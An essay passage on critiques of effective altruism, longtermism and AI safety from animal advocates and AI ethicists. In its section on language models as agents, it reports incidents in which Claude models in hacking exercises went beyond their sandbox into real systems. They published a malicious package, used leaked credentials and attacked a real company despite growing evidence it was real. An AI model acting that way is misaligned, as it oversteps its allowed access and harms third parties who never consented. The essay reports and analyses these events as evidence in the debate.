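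The answer also depends on how much money a cause already has. GiveWell requires programmes to do a minimum amount of good per dollar, and in 2026 it lowered that minimum from eight times its benchmark to six because it expected more donations. A programme that only just meets the new minimum does a quarter less good per dollar than one that only just met the old one, so diverting a dollar from it loses less good. The loss may be much greater for small animal charities that cannot fill their budgets.

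### Stories about extinction and public concern

The evidence on attention comes mainly from the argument over AI, where critics from AI ethics say that talk of extinction distracts people from the technology's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

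Participants in each experiment read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. Depending on the study, participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter.

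The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12, although the second increase could easily be chance given the number of hypotheses tested.

One result did suggest distraction: in the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the same correction. The result did not replicate in the larger third study, where ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants consistently thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

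This is good evidence that reading a few stories about extinction does not make people stop worrying about bias or misinformation, but much weaker evidence about institutions. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could raise one score without lowering another, whereas an editor with one front page, a legislator with time for one bill or a funder with a fixed budget has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments count against a simple effect on individuals but leave open what happens to funding, regulation and public agendas. It contrasts the experiments with Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

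The experiments also compared AI's risks with one another. The book's editors were worried about animals and people in poverty, and someone could stay concerned about biased algorithms while forgetting about both groups.

Critics who make the distraction argument say that warnings about extinction feed hype and investment, which then distract people from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development that followed made people worry about extinction. Even if the warnings did help to cause the AI boom, critics would still have to show that the boom reduces attention to AI's harms, when it might well increase it.

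### Animal advocates turn to AI

Donors connected with the AI industry gave about $40 million to help farmed animals in the first seven months of 2026, according to *A tech podcast inspired AI workers to donate $40 million* (Fore 2026). The estimate came from Lewis Bollard, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on farmed animals. In August 2025 Bollard had appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, and Patel then offered to match $250,000 in donations. Listeners used up the match in less than two days, and the campaign raised $2.3 million.

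Advocates expect much more. According to *The $120 Million Question*, the four largest funds in effective animal advocacy could absorb about $120 million in new money in a year, nearly half the total that Stray Dog Institute counted for the whole movement in 2024. It expresses hope for major donors from the AI company Anthropic in particular. In *The AI Windfall*, an essay from August 2026, Bollard proposed using the new wealth to end cages across Europe and the Americas and to stop the slow suffocation of farmed fish.

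The AI boom is funding work to help hens, so it would be odd to call this diversion. Crary's older charge of moral corruption fits better, because the donors' wealth comes from an industry that advocates might otherwise want to criticise. The AI money could also prove unpredictable. Bollard asked other donors to make longer commitments, which would help charities cope if it did, and advised them not to keep all their own wealth in AI shares.

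Some of the work is about AI itself. Bollard wants advocates to use it to speed up their campaigns and improve meat substitutes. Animal Ethics, a charity that works on wild and farmed animals, sought funds for 2026 to translate a documentary on how AI may change farming and advocacy. Others want AI companies to train their models to consider all sentient beings. A sanctuary manager could reasonably see the last two as diverting money and attention, since neither feeds an animal this year. The advocates could answer that AI will affect how farms treat animals whether or not anyone speaks up for them, and that a movement that ignored this would fail the same animals. A tool that catches companies breaking their welfare promises would satisfy both sides, but the value of a film or a change in a model's training is harder to judge.

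Forecasts about AI could also change which animal campaigns get money. Some advocates argue that if AI transforms the economy, a company's promise about eggs may lapse because the company, or even the egg industry, no longer exists. If there is a 10 per cent chance of such a disruption each year, a benefit due next year keeps 90 per cent of its value, while one due in ten years keeps only about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰). Donors who accept this reasoning will favour quick reforms over slow attempts to change laws and industries, and Crary thought EA already undervalued those attempts. The change would not show up in a breakdown of spending by cause, because all of the money would still go to farmed animals.

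## The critique in the dispute over AI safety (2023 to 2026)

AI workers' donations to help hens are one sign of how close effective altruism has come to the AI industry. Williams (2026) complained in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement was too close to AI companies and "too open to handing the future to AI". Other critics had been objecting to the movement's closeness to AI companies since before Adams, Crary and Gruen published their book, and few of them came from animal advocacy.

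### Critics outside animal advocacy

Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, set out an early version of the critique in *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (Current Affairs, 2021). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had said that climate change would not be an existential risk without a "runaway scenario", in which warming feeds on itself. Torres explained the remark with arithmetic like Bostrom's, in which benefiting a tiny fraction of the 10²³ people who might live if humanity settled nearby galaxies counts for more than lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty. Tallinn and Elon Musk had both given large sums to Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Torres thought rich donors liked the philosophy because it excused them from worrying much about poverty or the climate.

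Torres then worked with the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru on *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), a paper about why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, and several of the other movements involve related hopes about superhuman machines and settling space. Gebru and Torres traced the pursuit of AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argued that the racism and ableism of that tradition survive among people building AGI, and that these people talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability. They wanted researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because people can write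 safety protocols for those.

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan replied that the seven groups share starting assumptions more than conclusions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay kills people whom AI could have saved. Brennan compared the groups to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar. Brennan thus concedes that the label can help outsiders, but the comparison also shows why it is a poor guide to what any one person believes. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

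More recent critics from AI ethics have relied less on ancestry. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates the effects of automated systems, accepts that long-term risks matter. Its main complaint is that figures for the chance of an AI catastrophe are falsely precise, because they come from asking experts for their opinions and not from repeated trials, as a coin's chance of landing heads does. Like Crary on climate change, AlgorithmWatch also suspects that longtermists neglect indirect dangers. Human rights abuses, for example, might weaken a democracy, which might then fail to cooperate with others, and this might leave people unable to deal with an existential threat. AlgorithmWatch thinks this route to disaster gets too little attention because it is hard to model.

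The book's editors share these critics' suspicion of rich donors and their concern for people whom existing institutions harm, but differ from them on what should replace longtermism. According to the summary of her 2025 podcast with Population Balance, Crary objects that effective altruists offer either "incremental welfarism or galactic transhumanism", while she wants the liberation of both animals and people. Most AI ethicists have no view on animal welfare reforms such as larger cages. Torres has called for "attunement to nature and our animal kin", but the book's contributors have run sanctuaries and campaigns. They treat social movements as sources of knowledge about what to do, and Gruen treats relationships of care the same way.

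Gruen does not seem to have commented publicly on AI. Gruen's interview with Tremain (2025), in *Dialogues on Disability*, covered teaching in prisons, defending parrots, and writing one book about entangled empathy and another about zoos. The nearest connection to AI is disability. Gruen criticised the ableism of judging animals by what is "typical" of their species, and Quinn (2026), in *Disabling Intelligences*, discusses a book that links mistaken ideas about AI to the legacy of eugenics.

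### Crary on transhumanism and moral cover

On 17 April 2026, Crary gave a public talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (Crary, 2026), that goes further into AI than the book did. She spoke only for herself. She began by reversing the usual story, in which longtermism grew out of effective altruism. As a graduate student, Bostrom joined an email list run by the Extropians, a group of transhumanists, and in 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. When he coined "existential risk" in 2002, he meant threats to humanity's potential to develop into the posthumans that transhumanists imagined. Yudkowsky, who was on the same list, used the phrase "effective altruism" in a blog post in 2007, four years before the movement adopted the name. Ord was active on one of Yudkowsky's blogs by 2009. The popular books by Ord and MacAskill never mention transhumanism.

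Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism: Doing transhumanism better*, documents much of the same path. In 2002 the transhumanist James Hughes told others in the movement that they would win more support by stressing safety and fairness and giving up their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots". Yudkowsky's project changed from building a "Friendly AI" that would bring about a wonderful future to making AI safe. Gleiberman calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism.

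The dates are good evidence that Bostrom's longtermism came out of transhumanism. The Trojan horse claim is harder to establish, because it requires that the movement's founders hid their aims. Crary infers what Ord knew partly from his presence on a blog, and someone who had read Singer on poverty and Bostrom on extinction could have reached Ord's position openly. Even if the first people to warn about dangerous machines hoped to live forever, their warning could still be correct.

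In the second step of her talk, Crary argued that longtermism gives AI companies moral cover. If AGI is the way to a glorious future, then building it looks like charity, and its present harms seem worth accepting. Musk has said of his businesses, "They are philanthropy", and he called one of Bostrom's papers "likely the most important paper ever written". Crary also discussed funding. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn helped to found, received $14 million from Musk and $650 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach had suggested in Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022) that a billionaire who fears regulation of a technology's immediate harms might fund thinkers who worry about distant ones, so that the public believes someone is dealing with the "big" threat.

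The Future of Life Institute is an awkward example, however. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training its most powerful systems for at least six months. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) reports that more than 30,000 people signed it. The safety researcher David Krueger went further before a Canadian parliamentary committee, arguing that governments could sharply slow the AI race by keeping the necessary chips and energy from everyone (openparliament.ca). A company looking for cover would be unlikely to choose proposals like these. Crary also says that AI leaders have been moving from fear of AGI to "accelerationism", a wholly positive view of the technology. If so, they may no longer need longtermists to make excuses for them.

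Her claim is stronger when it is about particular companies and people. Dan Hendrycks, who works on AI safety, points out in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of two central EA organisations, is now a strategist at the AI company Anthropic and is married to its president. Such ties give people reasons to believe that their friends' company should be the one to build AGI, though they don't show that anyone is insincere. In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport described something close to moral cover. He called OpenAI's handling of a hacking test negligent, comparing it to sending experimental driverless cars onto a motorway, and thought the company had probably justified it by the "far grander goal of summoning a digital God". He added that OpenAI's interest in selling shares to the public might have mattered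 too.

### Whether safety crowds out ethics

Crary's third step is about the division between AI safety and AI ethics. She defines AI safety as work on "the 'existential risk' of a theoretical rogue AGI", which leaves privacy, biased algorithms, fake news, exploited workers and energy use to AI ethics. She says people in AI safety often try to block regulation that deals with the problems left to AI ethics.

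The camps' names cause some of the trouble. As Bristow and colleagues point out, using "safety" only for extinction implies that a biased police system is not a safety matter for the people it wrongly picks out. They found that the camps differ in values and training but also agree on a good deal. Both think technology companies rarely take responsibility seriously, and both support many of the same rules.

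The mathematician Olle Häggström, whose sympathies are mostly with AI safety, expected to find AI safety and AI ethics each telling the other to be quiet. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), he reports that these demands came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He argues that the two need not compete, because worry about extinction might make people take all of AI's effects on society more seriously, and ethics could gain attention even if its share fell. One early study found that attention to AI ethics grew substantially in the months after the extinction warnings of spring 2023, though other events could explain the growth. Hoes and Gilardi's later experiments also suggest that worrying about extinction need not make individuals less concerned about AI's other effects.

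Critics answer that budgets and legislative time are limited. AlgorithmWatch points to the US Senate, where a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the chamber's work on AI policy. This is evidence that one funder's views reached the people who set the agenda. To show that existential risk crowded out other issues, critics would also need to identify a measure on bias or surveillance that the senators dropped to make room for it.

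How much the two camps compete probably depends on the proposal. A law that forces companies to report accidents and admit outside inspectors would help both, but a grant for the mathematics of controlling superhuman systems does nothing for a worker given unfair shifts by scheduling software. AlgorithmWatch thinks cooperation is impossible in principle as long as longtermists multiply every risk by countless future generations, because present harms can then never take priority. That is a fair description of some longtermists, but the objection applies only to those who weigh risks this way.

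### Language models as agents

The last step of Crary's argument is that AGI may not be coming. She described agency as the ability to step back from an impulse to believe or do something and ask whether one should. She saw no clear reason to expect large language models, which learn patterns from text, to acquire it. Without agency, she argued, they could not improve themselves and set off an explosion of progress. She called the belief that AGI is imminent "more religious than scientific" if it rests on hopes that new abilities will simply emerge.

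Language models were already working as agents when she spoke, pursuing tasks through many steps without help. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes in detail four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises. Each exercise asked a model to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. The instructions said there was no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

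Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. After failing to find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but attacked it anyway because it had the same name as the fictional one.

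Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic tested this by rerunning the model from points in the record with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic called this recklessness combined with biased reasoning.

Crary could reply that none of this is agency in her sense, and she might be right. But if she is, the inability to step back and ask whether to continue is part of the danger. A system that lacks this ability but can work around obstacles for a day is more worrying than one that can do neither. The argument that language models are harmless because they lack human judgement fails for the same reason.

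The incidents also make it hard to describe the risk from uncontrolled AI as merely theoretical, though they were far from catastrophic. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between models and no attempt to hide evidence, and it had switched off the safeguards that ordinary users get. Human carelessness explains part of what happened, which supports Newport's charge of negligence, but not all of it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a separate test, in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

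These events bear on whether people can control the systems they are building now. They don't support Bostrom's arithmetic, which concerns larger questions. A break-in at a security company is no evidence about how many people will live in the next billion years, or whether existential risk will fall after this century.

### Counting only people alive now

That smaller question is enough to justify a lot of work on AI safety. Häggström suggests dropping the phrase "long-term", since many experts think the decisive moment may come within a decade. Brennan similarly says that hardly anyone reorganises their life around a one-in-a-billion chance of saving future digital minds, and that people who work on AI risk mostly think the danger is large and close.

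Suppose that AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the next twenty years, which is a tenth of Ord's estimate for the century. Ignoring people who would die of something else first, the expected loss is

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 lives.

If $10 billion of safety work reduced the chance of catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, it would save 8 million lives in expectation, at $1,250 each, a quarter of the $5,000 assumed earlier for a good health charity. But if the chance is only one in a million, spending the same $10 billion to eliminate it would save 8,000 lives in expectation, at $1.25 million each. The case depends on guesses about the danger and about what the money can do, and AlgorithmWatch's complaint about false precision applies to both.

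Even so, several of the book's objections no longer apply. The sum includes no possible people, so the intuition of neutrality gives no reason to reject it. Thorstad's point about later centuries doesn't matter either, because the benefit arrives within the lifetimes of people already born. The charge that longtermists sacrifice the living for the unborn does not apply. Crary's complaint in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* about comparing wellbeing across centuries is much weaker here, though she could still object to settling moral questions by addition.

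Her objections about power still apply. The owners of the fifteen systems that installed the package had no say in whether Anthropic should run the test. Anthropic has since hired METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate, but the company had to agree to the investigation and its scope. Funding raises a similar problem. In October 2026 the London School of Economics announced a $5.3 million research group on the largest challenges from advanced AI. Weinberg (2026), in *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives*, reports that the donor is Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies much of Coefficient Giving's money. The gift may produce excellent philosophy, but a few donors still greatly influence which questions philosophers are paid to study.

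The group will also study how to weigh the interests of humans, animals and perhaps artificial beings. The calculation above gives animals no weight, so a catastrophe that killed every hen on Earth would count the same as one that spared them. The editors would want animals included, though several of the book's contributors would dislike weighing interests.

Some people in AI safety have started to worry about extending moral concern to other species. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called efforts to protect humanity from AI "speciesist", a word that animal advocates use for prejudice against animals. Hendrycks argues in his essay that utilitarians could reach the same conclusion. If AIs can feel more pleasure than people, then someone who treats all species impartially should give the AIs the resources, even at the risk of human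 extinction. He prefers a theory he calls Eigenism, in which people care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are.

This sounds like an ethics of care, and Gruen also starts from relationships. But people can appeal to closeness to excuse indifference to strangers, or to people of another race, as easily as to justify devotion to their children. Gruen told Tremain that the division between "human" and "animal" is as loaded as many other social divisions, and entangled empathy also applies to the relationship between a person and the hen they eat. Someone who shares that view could support keeping AI under human control and still ask what those humans will do to animals with it.
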